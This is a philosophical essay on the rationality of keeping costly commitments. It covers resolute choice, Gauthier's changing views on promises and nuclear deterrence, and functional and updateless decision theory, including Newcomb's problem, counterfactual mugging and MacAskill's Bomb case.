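| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret, all three on offer | Largest regret, only A and C on offer |
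|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | 9 | – |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | 10 | 6 |

When all three are on offer, she prefers A. But if she must turn down B before choosing between A and C, she will then prefer C, because she can no longer regret missing B's 10 dollars. A resolute agent would stick to A. But we cannot say that this gets her the best outcome, because when comparing the options in pairs, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. McClennen's condition avoids this difficulty by requiring the two selves to agree, but resolute choice then applies to fewer cases.

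### Six ways of being resolute

Gustafsson asks in *Money-Pump Arguments* what a resolute agent is supposed to be doing when she follows her plan, and finds six answers in the literature. He is replying to people who use resolve to escape money pumps, but most of his objections apply to other commitments too.

The simplest answer is that the agent acts against her preference. This is the only one of the six answers on which she is resolute in the strict sense. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because her preferences already include everything she cares about. Gauthier would say that she is still doing better than if she had never planned. Gustafsson replies that never having planned is no longer one of her options. The traveller in town is already out of the desert, and is choosing between paying and keeping his money. The disagreement over the toxin is the same.

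On two other answers, adopting the plan changes the agent. Either she revises her preferences so that she now wants to carry it out, or she loses the ability to do anything else. Gustafsson says that if she has to revise her preferences to avoid exploitation, something was wrong with the original ones. (This doesn't apply to the hitchhiker, since nobody thinks it irrational to prefer having 1,000 dollars.) Against the second answer, people who have made a plan can plainly still depart from it. He adds that changing oneself in either way is a further option, which should appear in the decision tree with its own drawbacks. If they are serious enough, she will not take it. Where the change does work, the question of a ceiling doesn't arise, because she either no longer prefers to stop or can't.

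She might instead have a second-order preference for steadfastness, a preference about which of her preferences to act on. Gustafsson would count this among her ordinary preferences, so the proposal becomes that she values sticking to plans. The value of keeping the plan is then capped at whatever steadfastness is worth to her. But he doubts that it is rational to value steadfastness for its own sake, because her reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply and an opportunity she has already lost is a sunk cost.

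The economist Mark Machina gave an example in which the past seems to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, and tosses a coin to decide who gets it. Before the toss she is indifferent between the children, but once Abigail wins, the mother prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that a treat given fairly is a different outcome from one given unfairly. A traveller who pays because the driver relied on him can give the same reply. His reason is then more than his earlier decision to pay, so Gustafsson's doubt about valuing plans for their own sake doesn't apply. But a sophisticated traveller with the same values would also pay, so the example doesn't support strict resolve.

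On the last of the six accounts, the agent follows her plan unless she prefers not to. This never requires her to act irrationally, and it settles what to do when she has no preference between her options, though Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in departing from the plan in those cases either. She never has to give up an option she prefers in order to keep the plan.

### Can a decision create a reason?

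Gustafsson's claim that a past decision gives no reason to act is related to an objection called bootstrapping. Sun quotes John Broome's version of it in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*. Suppose you have no reason to do an act and no reason to avoid it, but you happen to decide to do it. If decisions create reasons, the balance of reasons now favours the act, and you ought to do it. Broome finds it implausible that you could make this true just by deciding.

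Sun replies that promises also create reasons, and nobody objects to that. If I promise to meet you at the airport, I have a reason to go that I didn't have before. She argues that resolutions work the same way within one person's life. When you resolve to watch only one episode of a show and then write, you give yourself an assurance that you can use in making other plans, for example by leaving less time for writing tomorrow. Resolutions also give you authority over your own conduct when temptation threatens it.

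She then considers the cases in which bootstrapping looks worst. If circumstances change, a resolution can lapse, as my promise does if your flight is cancelled. If the act is immoral, philosophers already disagree about whether promising to do it creates any reason, and one can say the same about resolving to do it. If the balance of reasons was already against the act, resolving to do it gives you a reason, but one too weak to tip the balance.

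Sun's answer to the last case makes it hard to use her account to justify a burdensome commitment. The only reason to drink the toxin is the resolution itself, and the illness is a reason not to, so her account presumably yields too weak a reason to drink. Other reasons can outweigh even a good resolution. In her example, a friend who has just been through a breakup asks you to watch television with her all evening, and that matters more than working on your manuscript. So the value of keeping a resolution has a finite limit, although Sun gives no scale for measuring it.

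The comparison with promises has another weakness. If you make me a promise, I can release you from it, but you cannot release yourself. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, notes that some philosophers reject promises to oneself because the promiser can cancel such a promise whenever she likes. She will be most inclined to cancel it when keeping it is most burdensome.

### Not reopening the question

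Richard Holton tries to explain why resolve is rational without treating the resolution as a reason to weigh against others. As Liberman explains, Holton thinks temptation usually corrupts people's judgement instead of overpowering it. A smoker who lights up has often persuaded herself that one more cigarette is fine. For Holton, a resolution consists of two intentions, one to act in a certain way and another not to let that intention be deflected. A smoker who resolves to quit intends to have no more cigarettes and not to reconsider. If she never reopens the question, her judgement has no chance to shift. Not reconsidering takes willpower, which Holton thinks is something like a muscle that people can strengthen by exercise and exhaust by overuse.

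Critics ask why the second intention should be any safer than the first. Liberman argues that temptation works by making it seem that there is a reason to do the tempting thing. If dropping the resolution is the only rational way to give in, there will seem to be an equally strong reason to drop it. She proposes replacing the second intention with a desire to keep the first, which she thinks can resist a temptation that an intention can't.

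Holton's account works best when the agent has good grounds to distrust her later judgement and little to lose by ignoring it. A smoker loses little by refusing to consider a cigarette that would have done her no harm. A mistake does more harm when the commitment requires a greater sacrifice, so a habit of not reconsidering that serves her well with cigarettes could be disastrous when her savings or her life are at stake. Sun suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people should not reconsider a resolution when their only prompt is something it was meant to withstand. Under this rule, the smoker should not reconsider because of a craving she expected, but she may reconsider if she learns something that changes the situation.

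The toxin case fits this account badly, because your judgement tomorrow that drinking is pointless will not be corrupt. You can already see tonight that it will be correct. Levy nevertheless cites Holton, alongside Gauthier and McClennen, in connection with the view that drinking is rational. The account might be made to allow this, since if you never reopen the question, you drink without weighing the illness.

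Holton's account therefore doesn't set the usual kind of limit on how much an agent may lose by keeping a resolution. As long as she doesn't reconsider it, she doesn't weigh the loss, whatever its size. If she does reconsider and judges that she should stop, Sun reports that Holton agrees it would be bootstrapping to count the resolution as a reason to go on. Someone who expects the toxin to put her in bed for a day might swallow it without reconsidering, but someone about to lose 9 million by keeping her word will almost certainly reconsider, and Holton's account then gives her no reason to keep it.

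## Promises, threats and Gauthier's limit on ruinous commitments

David Gauthier gave opposite answers, in 1984 and 1994, to whether a woman should keep her word when she will lose 9 million by doing so. In "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984), he argued that if it is rational to form an intention, it is also rational to act on it. It was rational for her to give her word, so she should keep it. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), he argued that keeping a commitment is rational only if the agent expects to do better by keeping it than if she had made no commitment. On this view she should break her word, because keeping it would leave her worse off than if she had never given it.

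### The 1984 view

Gauthier's 1984 paper is about nuclear deterrence. *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986), a reply to it, describes the kind of case in which deterrence is difficult. Nation B would like to attack nation A if A won't retaliate. A wants above all to avoid an attack, but if one comes, A will be better off not retaliating. B knows this, so it has no reason to take A's threats seriously.

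Suppose that peace is worth 100 to A, an attack without retaliation 20, and an attack with retaliation 0. B will certainly attack if A makes no threat, but the chance of an attack falls to 1 per cent if A sincerely intends to retaliate. Without the threat, A gets 20. With it, A's expected utility is

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99

On the 1984 view, A should form the intention. If B attacks anyway, A should retaliate and accept 0 when it could have had 20.

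According to Gauthier's later summary, an agent who follows this view decides whether to retaliate by reviewing her original reasoning, rather than by weighing the retaliation afresh. She goes ahead if she still thinks that reasoning was sound, given what she knew at the time. She may change her mind if the circumstances are quite different from those she expected, or if she finds that she never had good reason to make the threat, but not merely because the threat failed.

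The limit on how much A should be willing to lose is therefore the same when the threat is tested as when it is made. If retaliation would leave A at −7,000 instead of 0, the threat would still have an expected utility of 29, which is better than 20. A should then be willing to go from 20 to −7,000. The threat would not have been worth making only if retaliation left A below −7,900.

Kroon reads the 1984 argument as an appeal to the agent's integrity over time. On this reading, the person who retaliates is the same person who rationally formed the intention, and she has not changed, so it seems odd to call her irrational for carrying it out. Kroon replies that integrity counts at least as much against the intention. An agent who refuses to do vicious and useless things in every other part of her life has to explain how she can intend to do one here.

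Brams and Kilgour, who also wrote on deterrence, thought Gauthier's calculation made sense only if precommitments ensured that the threats would be carried out. But A would then be bound to carry out the threat, so there would be no later choice to judge.

### The harvest and the baseline test

In 1994 Gauthier started from promises, which he calls assurances to keep moral ideas about promising out of the discussion. In his harvest story, the farmer whose crops ripen first is selling her farm and retiring to Florida once they are in. She will have no more harvests to share and no reputation to protect, and she doesn't care about her neighbour. He is a good judge of sincerity and she is a poor liar. Suppose we rate how well her life goes at 5 if she harvests alone, 8 if they help each other, and 10 if he helps her and she doesn't help him. Once he has helped her, helping him in return lowers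 that rating from 10 to 8.

On the orthodox view, it is irrational for her to help him. He can work this out, so she ends up with 5. Gauthier considers an opponent, possibly Parfit, who accepts this and advises her to convince herself, falsely, that returning help is rational. The opponent judges each act by whether it makes her life go best from then on, much as one judges a belief by whether it is true.

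Gauthier thinks the comparison with belief is a mistake. The farmer's aim is that her life go well, so she should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the acts it makes possible. She can get her neighbour's help if her way of deliberating allows her to promise honestly, but not if she always does what is best from that moment on. Gauthier infers that the first way of deliberating is the rational one, and that the acts it recommends are rational too.

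Gauthier doesn't think that this justifies keeping every promise. Suppose someone promises to meet a friend tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that she needs the day to prepare for an interview that matters greatly to her future. If her absence would be only a minor inconvenience to the friend, Gauthier thinks it is rational for her to break the promise.

Gauthier rejects one possible explanation of this, the rule that an agent need only keep the promises it was rational to make. Suppose a buyer offers 100 dollars for something that she should know the owner would sell for 50. Her offer was a mistake, so the rule would allow her to take the object and not pay. But if the owner knew that she thought it rational to go back on any offer she later found excessive, he would be foolish to deal with her. She would then lose a purchase that was worth making even at 100 dollars.

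Gauthier's test asks the agent to compare two expectations:

1. how well her life will go if she now does the best thing compatible with her commitment;
2. how well it would have gone if she had made neither this commitment nor any alternative to it.

If the first is at least as good as the second, she should keep the commitment. If it is worse, the commitment was "foolish" in Gauthier's sense, and she should do whatever is now best for her, which might still be to keep it if breaking it would ruin her reputation, for example. The buyer should pay the 100 dollars if the object is worth more than that to her. The farmer should help, because 8 is better than 5, even though she could get 10 by not helping.

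The limit on the farmer's loss from keeping her promise is 5, the difference between 10 and the baseline. McClennen's condition gives the same limit in cases like the hitchhiker's.

### Why failed threats do not pass

In Gauthier's story of the shared lane, a farmer threatens to stop maintaining the lane. Without the threat, she would do the work alone. If her neighbour ignores the threat and she carries it out, the lane falls into ruin, which is worse for her than maintaining it alone. Under Gauthier's test, she should therefore back down.

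Other threats of this kind fail for the same reason. The threatener commits herself to doing something she likes less than giving way, since she would hardly need to commit herself if she had nothing to lose by carrying out the threat. Promises usually pass the test because the promiser has to keep her word only after the promise has got her what she wanted.

Gauthier knew that this conflicted with his earlier defence of deterrence, which he calls "personally somewhat embarrassing". He changed his mind because of what the agent learns when her threat fails. She made the threat because she believed that threatening was her best course, and now she knows that it wasn't. If she carries out the threat anyway, she disregards what she has learned.

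This argument is too quick. The agent never believed that the threat was certain to work, and Gauthier allows that she may have expected it to fail. She believed that it was a good bet, and one failure doesn't show that it was a bad one, just as a year without a fire doesn't show that it was a mistake to insure the house. Unlike the householder, who has already paid her premium, the threatener can still avoid her loss, but on the 1984 view she should not. So learning that the threat failed settles the matter only for someone who already thinks that results should count for more than the original odds.

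### A promise that turns out badly

The baseline test also releases some people from promises. In Gauthier's chance example, the farmer's promise is worth 6.4 in advance, against a baseline of 5, because it will probably leave her with 8. But if she is unlucky, helping in return will leave her with 0, while she can have 10 by not helping. She should still help on the 1984 view, because the promise was a good one to make, but not on the 1994 view.

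Her neighbour needs a promise that also covers the bad case, and he knows she would not keep it, so he doesn't help and she gets 5. Being free to back out in the bad case lowers her expected value by 1.4. Most promises could turn out badly, so a test this strict would prevent her from making many useful ones. The probability of the bad outcome makes no difference. Even if it were one in a million, she would still refuse to help when the bad outcome occurred, so her neighbour would have no unconditional promise to rely on.

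### Threats and promises as parts of a policy

Gauthier tries to avoid this result by looking at policies as well as single commitments. A firm might adopt a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating on one occasion may lose the firm money, even counting the effect on its reputation. But if the policy has kept prices up for years, the firm may still be better off retaliating than it would have been without the policy, in which case it should retaliate by the baseline test.

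The same reasoning can apply to the unlucky farmer if she makes her risky promises as a policy and has not yet sold her farm. After four good harvests, she is 12 ahead of where she would have been on her own. In the fifth year her luck fails, and keeping her promise reduces her lead by 5. She is still 7 ahead, so she should help.

How much a policy can cover depends on its size. Suppose that it consists of n separate threats, each of which gains G if it works, has a chance q of failing, and costs C if it fails and she carries it out. The first one fails. If she carries it out, she loses C and can expect (n − 1)[(1 − q)G − qC] from the remaining threats. She will still expect to come out ahead of having had no policy if

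C < (n − 1)(1 − q)G / [1 + (n − 1)q]

With a gain of 10 from each success and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the ceilings are as follows.

| Threats in the policy | Cost ceiling if the first one fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 90 |
| 101 | 495 |
| 1,001 | 900 |

As she adds more threats, the ceiling approaches but never reaches 990, the ex ante ceiling for a single threat with these odds. The ceilings on the 1984 and 1994 views are therefore almost the same for a large enough policy of similar threats. They still differ greatly for threats that are very unlikely to fail. If the chance of failure is one in a million, the ex ante ceiling is nearly 10 million, but the ceiling for a policy of 101 such threats is just under 1,000.

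An apocalyptic threat may look worth making in advance, but Gauthier argues that if it fails, the agent will lose more by carrying it out than she has gained, or can still expect to gain, from her whole policy. She would do worse than if she had never made threats, so carrying it out would be irrational. Knowing this, she could not sincerely intend to carry it out, so no policy she could adopt would include the threat.

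The ceiling on losses is then the policy's total benefit minus any losses from earlier failures. It is finite if the benefit is finite, even if the agent's utility has no lower bound. The woman facing a loss of 9 million stood to gain only 10 from her commitment. Keeping it would be rational only if her policy had brought her another 900,000 gains of the same size.

### Nuclear retaliation after 1994

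In the earlier example, the nation gets 0 if it retaliates. Its baseline is 20, because without the threat it would have suffered the attack and not retaliated. The threat therefore fails the test if it is treated as a single commitment.

A policy could in principle change this. Nuclear deterrence is usually a standing threat, which may work for a long time before it fails. If B would have attacked in the first year and the threat held it off for forty, the policy has given A forty years of peace. The harm from limited retaliation might be smaller than the benefit of those years. Gauthier's revised view therefore doesn't rule out every nuclear threat, and he writes only that rational deterrence is limited in ways he had failed to recognise. His view does rule out retaliation that would destroy the country or end human life, since no number of peaceful years would make up for that.

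Gauthier's calculation measures how well things go for the agent by her own standards. The people whom retaliation would kill in B therefore count only if A's leaders care about them. If they do, those deaths lower the value of retaliating and make it harder for the benefits of any policy to outweigh the loss from carrying it out. Gauthier sets the moral question aside in this paper, so an act that passes his test may still be monstrous.

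### What the limit costs

Gauthier concedes that his agent may be unable to make an apocalyptic threat even when she needs one to save herself from serious misfortune. He criticises the orthodox view because rational people who follow it sometimes do worse than they need to, but his own view has the same consequence, though in fewer cases.

In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh argues that the 1994 theory protects the agent from a very unlikely disaster only by exposing her to a guaranteed one. In the example, A gives up a prospect worth 99 and accepts a guaranteed attack, worth 20, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of ending at 0. Gauthier's own standard is how well the agent's life goes if she deliberates in a certain way, and by that standard the 1984 theory seems to do better.

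Gauthier answers that the 1984 theory also fails by that standard, because an agent who carries out an apocalyptic threat knowingly acts against her aim. He concludes that no account of rational deliberation can guarantee that an agent's life goes best as judged from every point in time. So his standard favors the 1984 theory if one applies it before the threat is made, and the 1994 theory if one applies it after the threat has failed.

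MacIntosh admits that intuitions conflict here. It can seem unimaginable that a rational person would knowingly bring about her own worst outcome. But keeping a promise also requires a sacrifice, since the farmer takes 8 when she could have 10, and MacIntosh thinks the sacrifice in retaliating differs only in degree. The promiser can console herself that she is still better off than if she had not promised. MacIntosh asks why that consolation should matter so much if making the threat has a far higher expected value than not making it.

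MacIntosh tries to settle the dispute by considering indirect ways of acquiring an intention. Suppose A's leader could have herself brainwashed into wanting revenge. She would then intend to retaliate, which would almost certainly prevent the attack. MacIntosh argues that the 1994 theory implies both that she should arrange the brainwashing, because otherwise her life will go worse, and that she shouldn't, because it would give her an irrational intention. No one can follow a theory that implies both.

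This holds only if it is irrational to cause oneself to have an irrational intention, and Parfit denied that it is. Gauthier could agree with Parfit and tell the leader to go ahead, but that reply would be awkward because he had criticised his opponent for making rationality defeat itself in just this way.

MacIntosh also doubts that either theory gives the agent a stable reason to keep even a promise. Before the harvest, the farmer best serves her aims by intending to return her neighbour's help, but once he has helped, she best serves the same aims by intending not to return it. If she should have whichever intention best serves her aims, she should then change her mind, as on the orthodox view. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. Strictly, the 1994 test applies to the commitment she has already made, not to the intention that would be best for her now. Still, she can ask why she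 should keep using the test once it has got her all the help it can, and Gauthier has to say more than that it was useful earlier.

### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh's own solution is that a rational agent would change her desires. A's leader wants above all to prevent harm, but she would come to want retaliation even more in the one case where she had to threaten it and was attacked anyway. The change is a good bet by her old desires. Once she has made it, she most wants to retaliate, and going back to her old desires would be a mistake by her new ones. She never acts against her preferences, so the reversion problem does not arise.

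MacIntosh compares changing her desires with binding herself. She could install a doomsday device, or wear an exoskeleton she can't remove that would press the button for her, and few would call that irrational if it were her only hope of peace. New desires would have the same effect, except that retaliating would be her own act. He thinks a fully rational agent wouldn't need a hypnotist or pill, because her desires would change by themselves when the change was useful, just as her beliefs change with the evidence.

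If this is possible, only the ex ante ceiling limits how bad the result of carrying out the threat can be. Retaliation could still leave A at −7,000 by the leader's original desires, as on the 1984 view, but she would no longer count it as a loss. MacIntosh's proposal is a good way for her to avoid acting against her preferences, but the disaster is as large as before, so the proposal is a poor answer to someone who worries about its size.

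The comparison with belief is also doubtful. Evidence changes a belief by bearing on whether it is true, while the leader's new desire is useful only because of its effect on B. MacIntosh replies that usefulness is the only possible ground for changing a desire, because on the view usually credited to Hume, which he thinks Gauthier shares, wanting one thing instead of another is neither rational nor irrational. That may be so, but it shows only that the change would be permissible, not that people who see the advantage of wanting something will start to want it.

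### Threatening without good reason to follow through

Kroon agrees with Gauthier that a rational agent should not carry out an apocalyptic threat, but rejects his claim that she cannot make one. In Kroon's account, the agent imagines that the attack has happened despite everything she did to prevent it. This makes her so angry that, within the imagined situation, she chooses revenge even though she knows it would do no good. She then makes sure that she will have the weapons and that nothing, such as a lengthy review, would delay their use. Her opponents see this and are deterred.

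Kroon denies that the threatener must be irrational to do this. He compares her to a woman called Smith, who knows that a certain injury would make her psychotic, with terrible consequences for whoever inflicted it. A treatment could remove this danger, but Smith refuses it because the danger protects her. Her decision is rational, even though she would behave irrationally after the injury. Similarly, the threatener knows that her rationality is fragile and uses that fragility to make her threat. If the attack comes, she will retaliate only if she has had the bad luck to stop being fully rational.

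People who watch a violent film often imagine themselves acting with a courage or fury they would not show in real life. Kroon accepts that this can weaken a threat, especially one made on someone else's behalf, and he thinks it was always a problem for the American promise to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons. He expects anger to be a better guide to what the agent would do when the agent's own country would be attacked.

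Kroon also accepts that the threat then works only because there is a real chance that she will act irrationally. If his argument succeeds, a rational agent can make ruinous threats that Gauthier's limit would rule out. But the argument doesn't increase the loss she should accept once a threat has failed, and on Kroon's assumptions she should not retaliate at all.

### Choosing the baseline and the policy

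Gauthier uses no commitment as his baseline, but he could have chosen a different one. If the agent compares keeping her commitment with the best thing she can do now, she gets the orthodox view, and the ceiling is zero. If she compares it with the best commitment she could have made, the buyer who offered 100 dollars will refuse to pay, because an offer of 50 would have been better. Gauthier's baseline lies between these two, and he needs a reason for choosing it.

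Gauthier has a reason to reject the higher standard in the buyer's case, since no seller would deal with her if she used it. But the same reason counts against his own baseline. The farmer's neighbour won't deal with her unless she will keep her promise when her luck is bad, and B won't be deterred unless A will retaliate after the threat has failed. If losing useful deals is a good reason to reject the higher standard, it is hard to see why it isn't also a good reason to reject Gauthier's baseline. He seems to prefer his baseline because he is convinced that nobody should knowingly make herself worse off than if she had never committed herself. Many people will share that conviction, but his argument from useful deals doesn't support it.

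The boundaries of a policy raise a similar problem. Gauthier would say that the agent's intentions determine what counts as one course of action, so the theorist can't choose where a policy begins and ends. An agent who meant to make a single threat can't later claim that it belonged to a larger plan. The ceiling then depends on a fact about her, but she still decides what to intend, and she has a reason to make her policies as wide as she can. The widest would be a policy of keeping all her commitments. Its ceiling would be everything she has gained and can expect to gain from being able to commit herself.

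Suppose that Parfit's hitchhiker has such a policy. He has been rescued, has paid his driver, and is 99,000 dollars better off than he would have been without the policy. Years later he threatens a business partner, the threat fails, and carrying it out would cost him 50,000 dollars. He should carry it out, unless other commitments have used up what he gained from the rescue. Now suppose that another man has the same policy and makes the same failed threat to the same partner, but has never needed rescuing. He has gained only 10,000 dollars from his commitments and will gain no more, so he should back down. The two men face the same choice with the same consequences, and it is hard to believe that a rescue years ago should change what one of them ought to do.

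## Commitments that predictors respond to

Promises and threats influence other people only if those people predict that the agent will carry them out. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, involves a prediction but no promise, so the agent owes nobody anything. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which a woman faces a transparent box A, which holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box B, which holds either a million dollars or nothing. She may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in B if he predicted that she would take only B, and has left B empty otherwise.

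On causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects. Nothing she does now can change what is in B, and taking A adds 1,000 dollars either way, so she should take both. On evidential decision theory, she should choose the act she would be most pleased to learn she had chosen. If she takes only B, the predictor probably foresaw it, and her expected winnings are 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars. If she takes both, they are 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars. So she should take only B.

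The two theories agree if both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor fills B if he predicts that she will leave A behind if she sees both boxes full. Once she can see the million, she should take the extra 1,000 as well, according to both theories. The predictor foresees this, so followers of either theory nearly always find B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker.

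### Choosing a policy instead of an act

In Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, the agent treats her choice as the output of a fixed procedure that turns beliefs and goals into acts. A good predictor has to work out what that procedure will produce. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, which both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 although neither affects the other. When the agent imagines taking both boxes, she should therefore also imagine that the predictor foresaw it and left B empty. So she takes only B, even when she can see the million. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defines the theory in the same way.

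For a functional decision theorist, a mere correlation between an act and a bad outcome is not a reason to avoid the act. Suppose that a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers then get cancer more often, and under the simplest evidential theory people should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. But the lesion does not depend on a prediction of what anyone will decide, so a functional decision theorist who enjoys smoking will smoke.

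Several other theories judge an act by the policy or disposition behind it. Yudkowsky earlier proposed timeless decision theory. In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, the agent compares policies using the probabilities she had before she learned which situation she was in. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz places Justin Fisher's disposition-based theory in a family of theories on which agents should choose the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose. Christopher Meacham has considered a similar view, on which people should act as they would have bound themselves to act.

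None of these theories requires an explicit act of commitment. To bind himself, the hitchhiker would have to foresee the driver's offer, find a suitable device and pay for it. An updateless hitchhiker can wait until he is in town, ask which policy would have been best from the start, and pay. The driver can predict this even if the hitchhiker has never thought about such a situation before. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit oneself to an act, it must also be rational to act predictably as if one had, but Parfit rejected this inference.

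In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the most a commitment can cost and still be worth making depends on the prize. Suppose A holds x dollars. An agent who takes A only when B is empty expects 990,000 + 0.01x dollars, while an agent who always takes both expects 10,000 + x. The first agent does better as long as x is below about 989,900. This limit is close to the million dollars she gains because, as with most promises, she bears the cost only when she has received the benefit.

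### Paying after a lost toss

In a case called counterfactual mugging, the agent pays only when she has received nothing. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives her 10,000 dollars, provided he predicts that she would have paid him 100 dollars on tails. The coin lands tails, and he explains the game and asks her for the 100 dollars. She had never heard of the game before and will never play it again.

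Causal and evidential decision theorists both keep the money. An updateless agent pays because, before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars, while refusing had an expected value of zero.

To find the most she should pay, let q be the chance that she loses the toss, R the reward if she wins, C the price if she loses, and a the chance that the predictor is right about her. A policy of paying is worth (1 − q)aR − qC. A policy of refusing is worth (1 − q)(1 − a)R, since the predictor sometimes rewards her by mistake. Paying is better when

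C < (2a − 1)R(1 − q)/q

With a perfect predictor, this is the same as the ex ante ceiling for a threat that may fail, so it can also rise without limit. The ceilings for a reward of 10,000 dollars are as follows.

| Chance of losing (q) | Ceiling, perfect predictor | Ceiling, predictor right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10,000 | $9,800 |
| 0.1 | $90,000 | $88,200 |
| 0.01 | $990,000 | $970,200 |
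| 0.000001 | $9,999,990,000 | $9,799,990,200 |

If the predictor does no better than guessing, a is 0.5 and the ceiling is zero. The ceiling is also zero under Gauthier's and McClennen's tests, whatever the odds, because someone who has lost the toss would be better off if she had never had the policy.

The calculation also depends on how much of her knowledge the agent sets aside. Suppose that the predictor looks up a distant digit of pi instead of tossing a coin, and asks for money if the digit is odd. Before she knew the digit, the agent would have given it a 50% chance of being odd. But an odd digit could never have been even, so an updateless agent has to pay for the sake of a case that was mathematically impossible. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026), a post on the forum where much of this work first appeared, treats paying as correct and as an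 advantage of updateless theory over versions of functional theory modelled on timeless theory.

There may also never have been a time when she knew about the predictor's game but not the digit. She then has to reason from a state of knowledge she never had. She must set aside enough of what she knows to have something to gain by paying, but not so much that she loses her reason to expect such a predictor. There is no agreed rule for choosing that state of knowledge, so q has no definite value in the formula.

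### The bomb

The best-known objection to functional decision theory is in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left because he predicted that she would take Right, and he left a note explaining this. If he had predicted Left, he would have left that box empty. He makes only one mistake in 10²⁴ predictions. The agent has a happy life. She is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect, and no one will ever predict her choices again.

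On functional decision theory she should take Left. Let D be how bad this death is for her, measured in dollars, and compare the two policies she could have for the case in which she sees a bomb. If her policy is to take Left, the predictor almost always leaves Left empty and she pays nothing, but once in 10²⁴ times he makes a mistake and she burns. If her policy is to take Right, she almost always pays 100 dollars. The expected costs are

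Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D

Right: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × 100

Left is cheaper as long as D is less than 10²⁶ − 100 dollars.

Most people's values meet this condition, if one can express them in dollars at all. Someone who would run a one-in-a-trillion risk of burning to death to save 100 dollars counts that death as a loss of at most 10¹⁴ dollars, a trillionth of the ceiling. People run larger risks of a terrible death when they drive across town for a bargain. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict utility functions so that expected utility is always finite, but this doesn't help the agent, because one finite loss with a tiny probability can't make it infinite. A bounded utility function might make things worse, because if the worst possible outcome were less than 10²⁶ dollars below her present life, she should take Left whatever it contained.

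The ceiling is so high because the case stipulates an error rate that nobody could verify. Suppose that before seeing the boxes she thought there was one chance in a billion that the predictor was a fraud who placed bombs by tossing a coin. A policy of taking Left would then carry about a one in two billion risk of being blown up, and the ceiling would fall to about 200 billion dollars. Seeing the bomb would also give her overwhelming evidence of fraud, because a genuine predictor would almost never show a bomb to someone who takes Left. Bomb is therefore a poor guide to what a follower of the theory would do in practice, but MacAskill is entitled to stipulate the odds, and the theory still has to cover the case.

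MacAskill thinks the answer conflicts with a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this constraint, an agent who is certain what each of her options will bring should choose the one with the highest payoff. The agent facing the bomb has no relevant uncertainty, because she knows that one option costs her 100 dollars and the other burns her to death, so she should pay.

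But under this principle, the hitchhiker should also keep his 1,000 dollars once he is in town. People who follow it would not even honour good bets. Suppose a predictor offers two dollars to one on a fair coin, but pays only people who would pay after losing. Nobody enforces the debt, so someone who follows the principle would keep her dollar if she lost, and the predictor will therefore never pay her when she wins. A critic who thinks the hitchhiker should pay needs a different reason for avoiding the bomb. Gauthier's baseline test provides one, since under it the hitchhiker may pay his driver but the agent in Bomb should pay the 100 dollars.

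Abram Demski, who defends updateless theory and commented on MacAskill's draft, argues that the agent should be judged over all the cases she might have faced. By the odds stated in Bomb, an agent who takes Left will almost certainly do better than one who takes Right. Demski compares someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor and then calls the bet irrational. If 10²⁴ people with a policy of taking Left met this predictor, we would expect one to burn and the rest to save $100 each.

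The comparison with gambling defends the policy well but the act less convincingly, because the woman in front of the bomb, like someone whose threat has failed, can still avoid her loss. She is like a gambler who has lost everything she owns but can still choose not to hand it over. There is also no reason to think that the people who saved 100 dollars exist. They represent other ways her own life might have gone, and burning does not help any of them.

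Some defenders say she should consider whether she is real. MacAskill's predictor works by running a simulation of the agent. If that simulation also sees a bomb, someone who sees one can't tell whether she is the woman or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking Left hurts no one and saves the real woman 100 dollars. A comment published with MacAskill's essay points out that this argument requires her to care about the real woman even if she herself is the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she has no reason to help, and if she is real, she will burn if she takes Left. The argument also fails if the predictor uses some other method, and the 2026 post restates Bomb without mentioning a simulation.

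*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends functional decision theory against the Bomb thought experiment on the grounds that the agent's choice and the prediction both depend on her decision procedure. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog answers in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that the theory is too vague to recommend anything, and that its followers derive wildly implausible recommendations from it.

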